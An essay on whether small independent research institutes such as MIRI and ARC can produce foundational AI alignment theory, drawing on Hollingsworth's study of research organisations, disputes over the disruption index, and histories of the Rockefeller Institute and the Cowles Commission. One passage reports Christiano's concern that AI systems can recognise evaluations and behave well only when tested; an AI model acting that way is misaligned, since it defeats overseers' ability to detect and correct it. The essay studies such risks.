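# Can small independent institutes produce foundational theory for AI alignment?

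## What counts as an independent institute, and what as foundational theory?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. Nobody knows how to write "drive safely and comfortably" as a formula, so developers choose a measurable proxy and train the system to score well on it. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between this proxy and the true objective. It gives the example of a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. Suppose model A predicts a human's exact path along a wide road slightly better than model B does, but handles rare hazards worse. Because wide roads make up most of the data, A can score better than B while being much more dangerous.

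Developers deal with such gaps mostly by trial and error. Some researchers also want a mathematical theory of the problem, and a few have worked on one at small nonprofits outside universities and AI companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which aimed to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI says it concentrated on foundational mathematics from 2013 to 2018, and it now campaigns for a halt to AI development. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), also in Berkeley, in 2021. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, mentions its reputation for being unusually theoretical. ARC's researchers are trying to explain the behaviour of neural networks from their internal workings.

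### Why some researchers want theory

The usual way to align a model is to train it, test it, find bad behaviour and train it again. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes current methods as "empirically effective but theoretically fragile". They are fragile because a test covers only the situations it includes.

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), MIRI's research agenda, illustrates this with a 2002 experiment. Two engineers used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeated variation and selection, to produce an oscillating circuit. The resulting design used the tracks of the circuit board as a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. The engineers would never have seen this if they had run the search on a simulated board with only the features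 they thought relevant. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that confidence in a very capable system requires knowing precisely what problem it is supposed to solve and why this particular system should solve it. The second kind of knowledge isn't available until the system exists, but they thought work on the first could start at once. They compared that work to Claude Shannon's 1950 description of chess as a search through a tree of moves. No machine could search the whole tree, but programmers needed the idea of the tree before they could judge any shortcut.

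They also concede that in many fields application came before theory. Their claim is that safety-critical applications cannot afford that order.

Christiano gives a more recent version of the argument in *Returning to ARC* (2026). AI systems can already tell when they are being evaluated, and a system whose only goal was wide deployment would behave well in every evaluation, so further evaluations would not expose it. He puts the chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%. If they do, people would probably have months or years to find a replacement, and he would like some of the thinking done beforehand. He is arguing for a backup plan, and still thinks the large majority of alignment work should go into scientific understanding, with a bit of effort for fundamentally new methods.

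The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) takes a similar middle position. Its *Computational Complexity Theory* calls for formal guarantees alongside empirical observation, and expresses hope for concepts that would do for AI security what entropy did for information theory. UK AISI's wider research agenda treats such guarantees as one part of the argument that a system is safe.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center evaluate algorithms on paper and reject one as soon as they can think of a plausible story about how it eventually fails. This lets them consider many ideas, but the center acknowledges that they may miss methods that work because of some structure in real models that nobody has noticed yet.

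### Independence is usually partial

An independent institute is a research body that chooses its own staff and problems and is not part of a university or company. The Association of Independent Research Institutes (AIRI), a group of mostly biomedical institutes, gives a narrower working definition in *Check to See if Your Organization Qualifies for Membership*. A member needs its own board, incorporation, audited accounts and employees, and must be able to accept grants in its own name. These criteria are legal and administrative, so an institute could meet all of them and still study whatever its largest donor will fund.

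So it helps to ask about legal standing, money and choice of problems separately. Few institutes are independent on all of them:

- According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Frequently Asked Questions*, this institute in Princeton has an endowment and no formal links with Princeton University, but federal agencies, among them the National Security Agency, pay for some of its programmes.
- The Cowles Commission, an economics research group, was a corporation in its own right and worked in rent-free rooms at the University of Chicago.
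- MIRI answers to no parent body, but MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists only six contributors who have each given $500,000 or more since 2000, two of them anonymous.
- ARIA, a British government research agency, lists projects by two small theory groups, Timaeus and Dovetail Research, on its page for a programme with aims of its own.

A donor can affect an institute's research without directing it. In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers. It had strong reservations about the research and gave $500,000 instead. MIRI could still choose its problems, but Open Philanthropy's opinion of its research affected how many people MIRI could hire.

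### Two examples of foundational theory, and four tests

Foundational theory means the definitions, theorems and methods on which later workers in a field build. Expected utility theory is a good example. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in the 1940s, considered someone who must choose between gambles. Suppose this person can rank any two gambles and never ranks them in a circle. Suppose also that whenever A is better than B and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B, and that mixing the same third gamble into two others never reverses their order. Then there is a function $u$, the person's utility, such that for gambles $L$ and $M$, which give outcome $x_i$ with probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$,

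$$L \text{ is at least as good as } M \iff \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) \ \ge\ \sum_i q_i\,u(x_i).$$

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices meet four conditions acts as if maximising the average of some number that measures how good each outcome is, even though none of the conditions refers to such a number. Much of modern economics starts from this result. Von Neumann was one of the founding faculty of the Institute for Advanced Study, but Morgenstern worked at Princeton University, so only part of the credit belongs to an independent institute.

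Computability theory is the other example. In 1936, before general-purpose electronic computers existed, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing gave exact definitions of what a mechanical procedure can compute. The best-known theorem, in its modern form, is that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose there were such a program, H. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to check whether that program stops when run on its own text, and then does the opposite. If D ran on its own text, it would stop if and only if it did not stop, so H cannot exist.

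Both theories have properties that one can look for in newer work:

1. The result is precise. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, suggest a useful criterion: a precise theory can support two or more further levels of theory, where an imprecise one supports at most one. They point to economics, where (to the extent that the project succeeded) one can go from personal preferences and utility functions to markets, and from markets to inflation and recessions.
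2. Outsiders use it, meaning people who do not share the group's aims. An economist who studies insurance may have no interest in von Neumann's reasons for wanting the theorem.
3. It outlives the group. Other people still use and extend the work after its makers have closed, retired or changed course.
4. For alignment, it bears on the AI systems that developers are building.

The fourth test needs separate treatment because high-quality research can still be irrelevant. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review assessed MIRI's progress separately from the relevance of the problems it worked on. Open Philanthropy's technical advisors strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. They were objecting to the choice of problems, so better theorems on the same problems would not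 have answered them.

One way to pass the first three tests and fail the last is to prove things about the wrong quantity. PAC learning (for "probably approximately correct") is the standard mathematical account of learning from examples, and it has had a long life among people with all sorts of aims. The learner sees random examples $x$ from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and looks for a hypothesis $h$ with a low expected loss, $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[\ell(h,x)]$. A PAC guarantee connects performance on the sample with this expectation. But the developer chose both $\ell$ and $\mathcal{D}$, and if that choice gives too little weight to rare hazards, the guarantee holds and the car still crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua try to repair this by replacing the single proxy with a whole distribution $\mathcal{T}$ of requirements, each with its own loss, its own data and a threshold $\tau$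 for acceptable loss. The learner then tries to minimise the probability of violating a requirement drawn at random:

$$\mathbb{P}_{(\ell,\mathcal{D},\tau)\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[\ell(h,x)]>\tau\,\big].$$

This moves the theory closer to the alignment problem, but it leaves open how to choose requirements that capture what people want, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge.

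A theory can also be right about systems that nobody builds. Rice and Manheim distinguish a theory good enough to build an agent from one good enough to predict agents in general. The first has to let us understand and predict how at least one advanced system will act. The second has to do this for all advanced systems, including neural networks whose reasoning nobody can follow. The first is much easier to develop, but it won't help if companies build a different kind of system.

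A fair objection to the fourth test is that Turing's theory would have failed a version of it in 1936, when there were no computers for it to apply to. Work judged irrelevant at one time may become relevant later. I would still keep the test, because alignment theory that becomes relevant only after the dangerous systems are running comes too late to serve most of its purpose.

### Three questions that people run together

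"Can small institutes do this?" may be a question about ability, advantage or timing. The first is whether a small group can produce foundational theory at all, which one clear case would settle. The second is whether such a group is better placed to do so than a university or a company, which requires a comparison that includes some idea of what the same people would have done elsewhere. The third is whether the group can finish in time, which depends as much on the speed of AI progress as on the group.

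People often mistake evidence on one of these for evidence on another. In *MIRI's Approach*, an undated statement of its method, MIRI argues that people have had "reasonable success developing theoretical foundations for technical problems decades in advance". Its examples are Turing and Church on computation, Andrey Kolmogorov on probability and Shannon on chess. These examples show that theory can come before application, but they aren't evidence that small institutes can produce it. Turing was at Cambridge, Church at Princeton University, Kolmogorov at Moscow State University and Shannon at Bell Labs, the research arm of a telephone company.

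MIRI changed course in 2020, when its leaders became pessimistic that their research directions would succeed in time. That is a judgement about the deadline, and one could accept it while believing that the same programme would have succeeded with another 50 years. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. His estimate reflects both the difficulty of the problem and the shortage of time. Difficulty accounts for a good part of his pessimism, since he gives less than even odds that finding good explanations of neural networks is tractable.

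### Survivorship bias

The historical examples people remember are also mostly institutes that succeeded. Conclusions drawn only from those suffer from survivorship bias, because they leave out institutes that did not last long enough to be noticed.

The standard illustration comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied damage to American bombers during the Second World War. He also attended the Cowles Commission's conferences, according to Colorado College's *Cowles Commission*. Casselman's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* works through an example in which 380 of 400 planes return, 320 of them untouched and 60 with between one and five hits. If enemy fire brought down all 20 missing planes, it hit 80 planes and destroyed a quarter of them. Someone who looks only at the planes that returned sees 60 damaged ones and might decide that hits are fairly harmless.

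Wald could go further. Assume that a plane survives each hit with the same probability $q$. The planes that return with $m$ hits are then a fraction $q^m$ of those that would have taken $m$ hits if no hit were ever fatal. Dividing each count by the right power of $q$ restores the missing planes, and the total must be 80:

$$\frac{32}{q}+\frac{20}{q^2}+\frac{4}{q^3}+\frac{2}{q^4}+\frac{2}{q^5}=80.$$

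The solution is about 0.85, so each hit brings down roughly 15% of the planes that receive it. (In the popular version of the story Wald tells the military to put armour around the engines. Casselman found no such advice in Wald's memoranda, and very little evidence for the story's best details.)

The calculation works because Wald knew how many planes had taken off. Nobody seems to have counted the research institutes that set out to produce theory and closed without any. MIRI's list of precedents has the same gap, since it names people who founded a field but none who tried for decades and failed. Even a high count of successes can mislead. The Institute for Advanced Study reports that 46 of 64 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, have been faculty, members or long-term visitors there. But it also hosts some 200 visiting members a year from other institutions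 around the world, so it would have medallists among them even if it did nothing for their work. Cowles or the Institute for Advanced Study can show that lasting theory is possible outside a university department. Estimating the odds would also require records of the institutes that produced little, and few people write their histories.

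## What do studies comparing research organisations show?

The historian J. Rogers Hollingsworth spent more than a decade studying why some research organisations repeatedly make major discoveries while others almost never do. His *Research organizations and major discoveries in twentieth-century science* (2002) draws on case histories from about 200 organisations in Britain, France, Germany and the United States, all in biomedicine. He and his colleagues also studied a control group of organisations that had excellent reputations but rarely made major discoveries. This makes the study less open to survivorship bias than a history of famous institutes would be.

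Hollingsworth defines a major discovery as a finding or process that gives scientists in several fields a new way of thinking about an important problem. He relies on the scientific community's judgement to identify these discoveries, counting those that won a Nobel Prize in medicine (or in chemistry, if the work mattered to biomedicine), the Royal Society's Copley Medal, or the Lasker, Horwitz or Crafoord prize. He also counts discoveries that, before 1940, received ten Nobel nominations in three different years or reached a Nobel committee's shortlist. He credits each discovery to every organisation where scientists did part of the work.

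The organisations with repeated discoveries had six things in common:

- They were autonomous, in that they could appoint people and start new lines of research by their own criteria, without deferring to academic disciplines or outside authorities.
- They could move into new areas quickly.
- Their scientists covered a moderate range of specialities, and many individuals knew more than one.
- These scientists talked to each other constantly, over meals, in journal clubs and while writing joint papers.
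- Their leaders could see where research was heading, raise money for it, and criticise people's work while still encouraging them.
- They gave permanent posts to people with broad interests.

Hollingsworth also identified three obstacles, all more pronounced in very large organisations: sharp division into departments that did their own hiring and fundraising; central control of budgets, programmes and rules; and "hyperdiversity", a range of subjects so wide that people could not follow each other's work. His example of hyperdiversity is the high tables at Oxford and Cambridge colleges, where talking about one's research was bad manners because many other diners wouldn't have understood it.

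Only six organisations had enough breakthroughs for Hollingsworth to call them "national champions". Four were universities or parts of universities: Cambridge, the California Institute of Technology, Harvard's College of Arts and Sciences and the Johns Hopkins medical school. The other two, the Pasteur Institute in Paris and the Rockefeller Institute in New York, began as independent institutes. This is the closest thing here to a count of prizewinning work by type of institution, because the Institute for Advanced Study's 46 Fields medallists all spent time there but may have done their prizewinning work elsewhere. We can't turn two out of six into a success rate for independent institutes without knowing how many of the 200 organisations were independent. Germany's Kaiser Wilhelm and Max Planck institutes are also a large counterexample. They too were research institutes outside the universities,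 but according to Hollingsworth, all of them combined made fewer major biomedical discoveries than the Rockefeller Institute alone.

### The Rockefeller Institute

John D. Rockefeller founded the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research in 1901. His scientific advisers, who were mostly academics, leaned towards attaching it to a university. Rockefeller and his philanthropic adviser Frederick Gates refused, because they wanted scientists who neither taught nor treated private patients. Senior professors considered the new institute risky and stayed away, so its first director, Simon Flexner, hired what one of his scientists later called a "motley group", many of them immigrants. Hollingsworth thinks this helped the institute, because these people had no loyalty to the established disciplines.

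Flexner organised the Institute into laboratories rather than departments, and usually closed a laboratory when its head left. He was patient about results. When one young scientist moved to a new problem, Flexner told him to expect to spend at least two years finding his way and said he would ask for nothing before then. Only about one in twenty of the young scientists stayed permanently. Those who left often took a year's salary with them, which made them attractive to universities. According to Hollingsworth, the Institute accepted no money from outside the Rockefeller family until the mid-1950s.

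The scientists ate lunch at tables for eight, which were small enough to keep everyone in a single conversation. At one journal club, they all had to be ready to present a paper from outside their own field, since nobody knew in advance who would speak. Hollingsworth credits this routine with some of the Institute's discoveries. His main example is Oswald Avery, a physician who had spent decades studying pneumonia and had no formal training in chemistry or genetics. Avery wanted to know what substance could transform one type of pneumonia bacterium into another. He learned the necessary chemistry from colleagues at lunch and in their laboratories, and his most convincing evidence relied on enzyme research from the Institute's branch in Princeton. In 1944 he, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty published evidence that the substance was DNA. Several of the chemists he ate with were leading experts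 on proteins, and Hollingsworth describes the Institute as the dominant centre of the rival view that genes were made of protein.

Hollingsworth doubts that Avery could have made this discovery anywhere else at the time. He may be right, but there is no equivalent researcher at a large university to compare Avery with. Hollingsworth also acknowledges that the discovery, perhaps the most notable in the Institute's history, had little to do with the leadership of its director at the time, Herbert Gasser. The case therefore supports the point about conversation better than the point about leaders.

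The Institute became a graduate university in 1953, and by 1968 its scientific staff had grown from 99 to 303. Federal grants paid for much of the growth. Laboratories became larger and more inward-looking, the staff no longer all ate together, and attendance at the weekly lecture fell sharply. Deficits followed, reaching $12.3 million in 1990–91. Prizes are too slow a measure to show how growth affected the Institute's research. Several of the Nobel Prizes that its scientists won in the 1970s were for work begun under Gasser, who retired in 1953. Its scientists also won four major prizes in 1999 and 2000, when it was much larger than in Flexner's day.

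### How far does this apply to theory?

The Rockefeller Institute was small in some respects, but its budget was large. Rockefeller University's centenary history (2000) puts that budget in the first decades of the century at nearly half of all American spending on biomedical research. The figure comes from the university's own president, who cites no source, but it isn't absurd. Rockefeller pledged $1 million to the Institute in 1902, while CSPO's *Science Spawned by Foundations* gives the comparable federal appropriation in 1904 as $50,000. An institute with half the money in a field should make a large share of the discoveries even if it uses the money no better than average.

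Hollingsworth rejects this explanation because other rich donors endowed institutes at about the same time, among them the Phipps Institute in Philadelphia and the Memorial Institute for Infectious Diseases in Chicago, and none did as well. He concludes that money is necessary but matters less than strategy, structure, staff and leadership. The comparison would be more convincing if the institutes had had similar budgets. If the Rockefeller Institute had nearly half of the national total, the others had to share the rest with every medical school in the country.

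No alignment institute has ever had anything like that share of spending on AI research. But theorists don't need hospitals, ultracentrifuges or laboratory animals, so a theory institute can probably get by with much less. The difference in staff numbers is harder to dismiss. The Rockefeller Institute had 134 scientists in 1935 and 105 in 1941, after the Depression had cut its income. When Open Philanthropy considered a large grant to MIRI in 2016, it was thinking of four to six additional researchers. A group of ten can easily have lunch together, but it may lack the range of specialities that made the Rockefeller lunches useful.

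Hollingsworth also explicitly excludes what the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn called paradigm shifts, the rare occasions when a field replaces its basic framework. The discoveries in the study were made within existing frameworks, where other laboratories could repeat an experiment to see whether it worked. Computability theory was closer to the founding of a field. The study doesn't test whether the six features help with that kind of work. Some of them may, and autonomy seems the most likely, since a new field has no established department to do the hiring.

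I'm more worried that Hollingsworth and his colleagues already knew which organisations had won the prizes when they judged whether the leaders had vision and the atmosphere was nurturing. Gasser, for example, departed from Flexner's practice by keeping some laboratories open after their heads had died or left. He let two young chemists, William Stein and Stanford Moore, carry on after their chief died in 1944. They won a Nobel Prize in 1972, and Hollingsworth praises Gasser's eye for talent. If they had found nothing, Hollingsworth might have seen the same decision as a failure to close a declining laboratory. A stricter test would have people rate organisations on the six features without knowing their record, and then check whether the ratings predict discoveries.

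Hollingsworth relied heavily on interviews with Rockefeller scientists and presidents, and his funders included the Rockefeller Archive Center and the Rockefeller Foundation's study centre in Bellagio. This could easily affect his description of harmony and excellent leadership, though it does not affect the count of prizes.

In *Creating a Tradition of Biomedical Research* (2004), Stapleton, who directed the Rockefeller Archive Center, disputes the popular image of the Institute as isolated. Flexner was a trustee of the Rockefeller Foundation, a separate charity, for over fifteen years. The Foundation sent visiting researchers to the Institute from all over the world and ran a virus laboratory on its campus, whose staff used the same dining room. Hollingsworth calls the Foundation's support for the Institute very insignificant, but Stapleton reports gifts of more than $2.9 million between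 1914 and 1917 and another $4.7 million between 1915 and 1919. Rockefeller had reserved the right to direct the first sum, so it could be called family money that passed through the Foundation. Whichever account of the funding is right, the Institute could choose its own staff and problems while staying closely connected to the rest of its field.

The Santa Fe Institute reports that Hollingsworth recommended that American science agencies create more than two dozen small institutes, autonomous from universities but next door to them. His models were Rockefeller University, the Salk Institute in California and the Santa Fe Institute itself. The location matters for a small alignment institute because a neighbouring university gives it colleagues, seminars and students within walking distance that it doesn't have to pay for.

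### Do small teams produce more original work?

People who favour small institutes often cite a different body of evidence, on the size of research teams. The best-known study is by Wu, Wang and Evans, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, published in *Nature* in 2019. It covers more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They measured originality with the disruption index, which depends on what later authors cite. If later papers cite a given paper F and ignore the work it built on, F has displaced that work. If they cite F together with its sources, F has extended it. To compute the index, one sorts the later papers into three groups. $N_F$ of them cite F and nothing on its reference list, $N_B$ cite F along with something on the list, and $N_R$ cite something on the list and leave F out. The index is the first count minus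 the second, divided by the total:

$$D=\frac{N_F-N_B}{N_F+N_B+N_R}.$$

Suppose, for example, that F cites only one earlier paper, R. Of three later papers, A cites only F, B cites both F and R, and C cites only R. Each count is 1, so $D=0$. $D$ would be 1 if all three had cited F but not R, and −1 if all three had cited both.

The preprint of *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans 2017) reports that disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software as teams grew from one member to fifty. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, and 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist and allowed for subject matter. The pattern held in about 90% of disciplines.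 The consistent exceptions were engineering and computer science, the latter being one of the disciplines closest to alignment theory. Researchers in both fields publish much of their work at conferences that the database didn't include.

Later critics have found a serious problem with the index, which is that it depends on how many references a paper has. Suppose that F's authors add a second earlier paper, S, to their reference list. Suppose also that A cites S, and that another later paper, E, cites S but not F. F's contribution is exactly what it was. But A now counts as citing F together with its references, and E joins C among the papers that cite only the references. So

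$$D=\frac{0-2}{0+2+2}=-0.5.$$

F has gone from neutral to strongly "developing" because it cites one more paper. Larger teams tend to have longer reference lists, so they will score lower on the index whether or not their work is less original. Comparing scientists with themselves doesn't remove this bias if the same person cites more when writing with more people.

*The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) describes simulations in which longer reference lists alone were enough to reproduce the long decline in average disruption that earlier work had reported for real papers. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) reports that, before any correction, papers with 20 authors scored 0.247 lower than solo papers on a normalised scale. After adjustment for citations and reference list length, they scored 0.044 higher. Papers with two authors still scored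 lower than solo papers, but the gap shrank from 0.065 to 0.037.

Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, go further and reverse the original finding. They first reproduced the decline in disruption with team size, using about 47 million papers. They then randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until every team size had the same distribution of reference counts as solo authors. After this adjustment, disruption rose with team size.

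They also propose a replacement that scores a paper against each of its references separately and averages the scores. For a paper with $n$ references this is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_r D^{(r)}$, where $D^{(r)}$ is the old index calculated as if $r$ were the only reference. In the example above, F scores 0 against R (A cites only F, B cites both, C cites only R) and 0 against S (B cites only F, A cites both, E cites only S). The average is 0, the same as when F had only one reference. On this measure, mean disruption rises from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers with ten or more authors.

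Huang and Xie tested the new measure on six collections of famous papers, including Nobel Prize and Turing Award papers. Given a random famous paper and a random ordinary one, the new measure ranked the famous paper higher 94–98% of the time. The old index did so 26–79% of the time, and it did worse than chance on two of the six collections. The Nobel Prize papers had 6.45 authors on average, against 2.22 for papers from the same domain and decade.

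I don't think this establishes that large teams are more original. A heavily cited paper will tend to outweigh any single one of its references, so the new measure probably rewards citations, and both prizewinning papers and papers by large teams get more of those. Huang and Xie rule out reference count as the explanation for their measure's success, but citation count seems a more likely explanation. They also say that their result isn't causal, since large teams may have more money or choose different topics. Their analysis covers only papers and doesn't address the findings on patents and software. Still, most of the evidence that small teams write more disruptive papers came from the old index, which can no longer support that claim.

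### A small team is not a small institute

Even if the 2019 result had held up, it would be weak evidence about institutes, because Wu and colleagues counted the authors on a paper, not the people at their workplace. Avery's 1944 paper had three authors at an institute with around a hundred scientists, and they would have counted as the same size of team at a university with thousands of staff. Researchers at small institutes may also write papers with many outside collaborators.

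An alignment theory institute can be as small as a single team, but findings on teams may not apply to it directly. John Walsh, who studies science and innovation, notes in The Conversation that the effects in the 2019 study appear even among teams of one to ten people. He argues that small teams take more chances because less money and fewer careers are at stake. That makes sense for a team inside a larger organisation, whose members can move to another project if theirs fails. If the team is the whole institute, everyone may lose their job when one project fails. The institute could then have less incentive to take risks than a university, unless donors have agreed in advance to tolerate failure.

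James Evans, who co-wrote the 2019 study, advised funders in the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech* to act like venture capitalists and back many small, largely disconnected efforts, knowing that most would fail. His advice supports having many institutes, but it gives no reason to expect any particular one to succeed.

Another result in the 2017 preprint is a warning for donors. Among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from major government agencies, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may prefer cautious proposals, or that scientists may feel obliged to follow the plans they proposed. The finding relies on the same faulty index, and studies of long grants address the question more directly.

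### From a group to a field

Sociologists of science have also studied the close-knit groups, distinct from teams and institutes, that sometimes form around a new approach. Belver Griffith and Nicholas Mullins described them in "Coherent Social Groups in Scientific Change" (*Science*, 1972), and Mullins developed the idea into a model of how such a group becomes a field. In the later stages, according to Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, a cluster of researchers develops its own culture, attracts support and recruits students. The students then succeed and take jobs elsewhere, and the approach becomes a speciality spread across more than one institution. Whether a group gets this far depends on whether it has a research programme, meaning work that other people can continue.

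On this account, a successful group stops being the only one that works with its ideas. This is close to two of the four tests, use by outsiders and survival after the group has gone. The Rockefeller Institute fits this account well. By 1953, more than 200 of its former scientists were full professors or the equivalent at other American research centres. The institute kept only one young scientist in twenty, which looks harsh from the inside but also sent the other nineteen to work elsewhere. An institute that keeps all its people, or trains hardly anyone, would have to spread its ideas entirely through publications.

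The glossary adds that most groups are not successful, but gives no figure.

### The missing failure rate

No study appears to have measured how often independent theory institutes fail. Hollingsworth studied biomedicine, and he chose organisations with high reputations for his control group, so it would not have included an institute that closed after eight years without results. Studies of team size start from published papers, so they leave out groups that never published.

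Measuring how often independent institutes produce lasting theory would mean listing every institute that set out to produce theory, tracking each from the date it opened, and checking its results after a fixed period, say 20 years. Someone would have to decide which results counted as lasting, preferably without knowing where they came from. The list would probably be short, so the estimate would be imprecise even if no institute were missed. With one success among ten institutes, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%.

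## How did the Cowles Commission produce a lasting theory?

A well-documented history of one successful institute can show the order in which things happened, though not how often such institutes fail. The Cowles Commission for Research in Economics is a good case because it had a patron, a journal and a small staff for ten years before it did the work that made it famous. This suggests that those advantages were not enough on their own.

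### Colorado Springs, 1932–1939

Alfred Cowles, whose family owned part of the Chicago Tribune, ran an investment advisory service in Colorado Springs. Most market forecasts around the crash of 1929 had been far too optimistic, so he closed his own forecasting service and tested other people's. Kapuria-Foreman's *The Cowles Commission* reports that he examined the stock picks of 16 financial services and 20 insurance companies, and the market advice in 24 publications from 1928 to 1932. The best forecaster did only slightly better than chance, and the worst did much worse.

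Cowles wanted to know what moved markets. Harold Davis, a mathematician he consulted, pointed him to the Econometric Society, a new international group that hoped to make economics more mathematical and statistical. The Society wanted a journal but couldn't pay for one. In October 1931 Cowles offered to cover the journal's losses and to fund a research organisation under the Society's guidance, with a budget of $12,000 a year. The Commission became a non-profit corporation in September 1932. INFORMS's *Cowles Foundation (Yale/Chicago)* quotes its charter, which gives the Commission's purpose as the study of "economic theory in its relation to mathematics and statistics". The journal, *Econometrica*, first appeared in January 1933.

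The Commission produced little theory over the next seven years. Its most important activity was a summer conference that lasted most of July. *Trygve Haavelmo at the Cowles Commission* (Bjerkholt, 2013), a history based on the participants' letters, describes a memorandum that the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch wrote for Cowles in 1937. Frisch told Cowles that the Commission had only one systematic project, Cowles's own study of share prices. He proposed a second, on how an economy would respond if a government changed something in it. This would require "structural" relations, which stay the same when some other relation changes.

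Cowles could not find anyone to lead such work. Candidates thought Colorado Springs was too far from the large universities, and the Rockefeller Foundation refused him a grant. In April 1938 he had to withdraw a tentative offer of $8,000 a year to Jacob Marschak, who directed the Institute of Statistics at Oxford.

### The move to Chicago

Cowles's father died in January 1939, and Cowles moved to Chicago to manage the family's businesses. Within weeks he offered to bring the Commission to the University of Chicago. At the time, the Commission had nine staff and an income of $27,000 a year. The University would provide free offices and pay about half the salaries of the research director and two associates, who would teach in return. A vice-president worked out that the University would gain six units of teaching and save $2,652.

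The move did not transform the Commission's research. On the University president's advice, Cowles appointed Theodore Yntema, a statistician at its business school, partly because Yntema would not mind making way for a "great man" later. War work soon took up much of Yntema's time, and he resigned in September 1942. The chairman of the economics department warned that the University might soon have a "white elephant" on its hands. University officials collected 28 names for a successor and chose Marschak. When he arrived in January 1943, almost all the research associates had left for war work or teaching.

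Marschak was born in Kiev and had fled first Russia and then Germany. He had spent the previous few years in New York, where he got to know the work of Trygve Haavelmo, a student of Frisch's who had come to America in 1939 for a planned nine months and stayed on. Haavelmo was working on a problem that had troubled economists for years.

### The identification problem

Suppose that buyers' demand for a good depends on its price $p$ and their income $y$, while sellers' supply depends only on the price:

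$$\text{demand: } q = 10 - p + y, \qquad \text{supply: } q = 2 + p.$$

An economist cannot observe either equation, only the price and quantity that satisfy both. Setting them equal gives $p = 4 + y/2$ and $q = 6 + y/2$. When income rises from 0 to 2, the price goes from 4 to 5 and the quantity from 6 to 7. The line through these two points has a slope of +1 and is the supply curve, because income shifted the demand curve while the supply curve stayed fixed. The data therefore don't show how buyers respond to price.

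A different demand equation, $q = 6 + y/2$, in which buyers ignore the price, fits these data equally well. With the same supply curve, it also gives a price of 4 and a quantity of 6 when income is 0, and a price of 5 and a quantity of 7 when income is 2. The two demand equations give the same price and quantity at every other level of income too, so collecting more data of this kind would never tell them apart.

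But the two demand equations predict different effects of a tax. Suppose the government taxes sellers 2 per unit while income is 0. Sellers now keep $p-2$, so supply becomes $q = p$. With the original demand equation, the quantity falls from 6 to 5. With the replacement, it stays at 6 and buyers pay the whole tax. An economist could fit past data perfectly and still get the tax's effect wrong, which is why Frisch had asked for structural relations.

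The missing information has to come from outside the data. We could identify the supply curve only because we assumed that buyers' income doesn't affect sellers directly. If income might affect them, the same two points would no longer identify supply either. To find the demand curve, we need something that shifts supply but not demand, such as rainfall. If good rain adds 2 to supply while income stays at 0, the price falls from 4 to 3 and the quantity rises from 6 to 7. The demand curve is the line through these two points, with slope −1.

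The Commission's researchers turned this reasoning into general conditions. In a system of $G$ linear equations, the data can identify an equation only if it omits at least $G-1$ of the variables that appear in the system. Here $G=2$, so an equation must omit at least one variable. The supply equation meets this condition because it omits income, but the demand equation omits nothing and doesn't meet it. A further condition requires that the omitted variables make enough of a difference in the other equations.

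### What Haavelmo and Koopmans supplied

Real markets also have random disturbances, and these cause trouble even when the equations are identifiable. Hold income fixed at 0, add a random shock $u$ to demand and an independent shock $v$ to supply, and fit a straight line to the resulting prices and quantities by least squares, the usual method. With many observations its slope approaches

$$\frac{\sigma_u^2-\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_v^2},$$

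where $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_v^2$ are the variances of the shocks. If the variances are equal, the slope is zero. The economist would conclude that price and quantity are unrelated, although buyers and sellers both respond strongly to price. More data would make this wrong answer more precise.

Haavelmo's remedy was to treat the whole system of equations, including the shocks, as a single statement about how probable each set of observations is. Statisticians already had methods for estimating and testing such statements. He told a colleague in 1944 that "nothing good, I believe, can come out of logical inconsistency", and that economists who fit equations one at a time will sooner or later make assumptions about one that contradict their assumptions about another.

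The Dutch economist Tjalling Koopmans joined the Commission in July 1944. He had wanted to rebuild an existing model of the American economy, but turned to the statistical methods that any such model would need. With Herman Rubin, a mathematics student the Commission had hired at 17, and later Roy Leipnik, he worked out how to estimate a whole system of equations by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. Their work became the longest and best-known part of *Statistical Inference in Dynamic Economic Models*, the Commission's tenth monograph, published in 1950.

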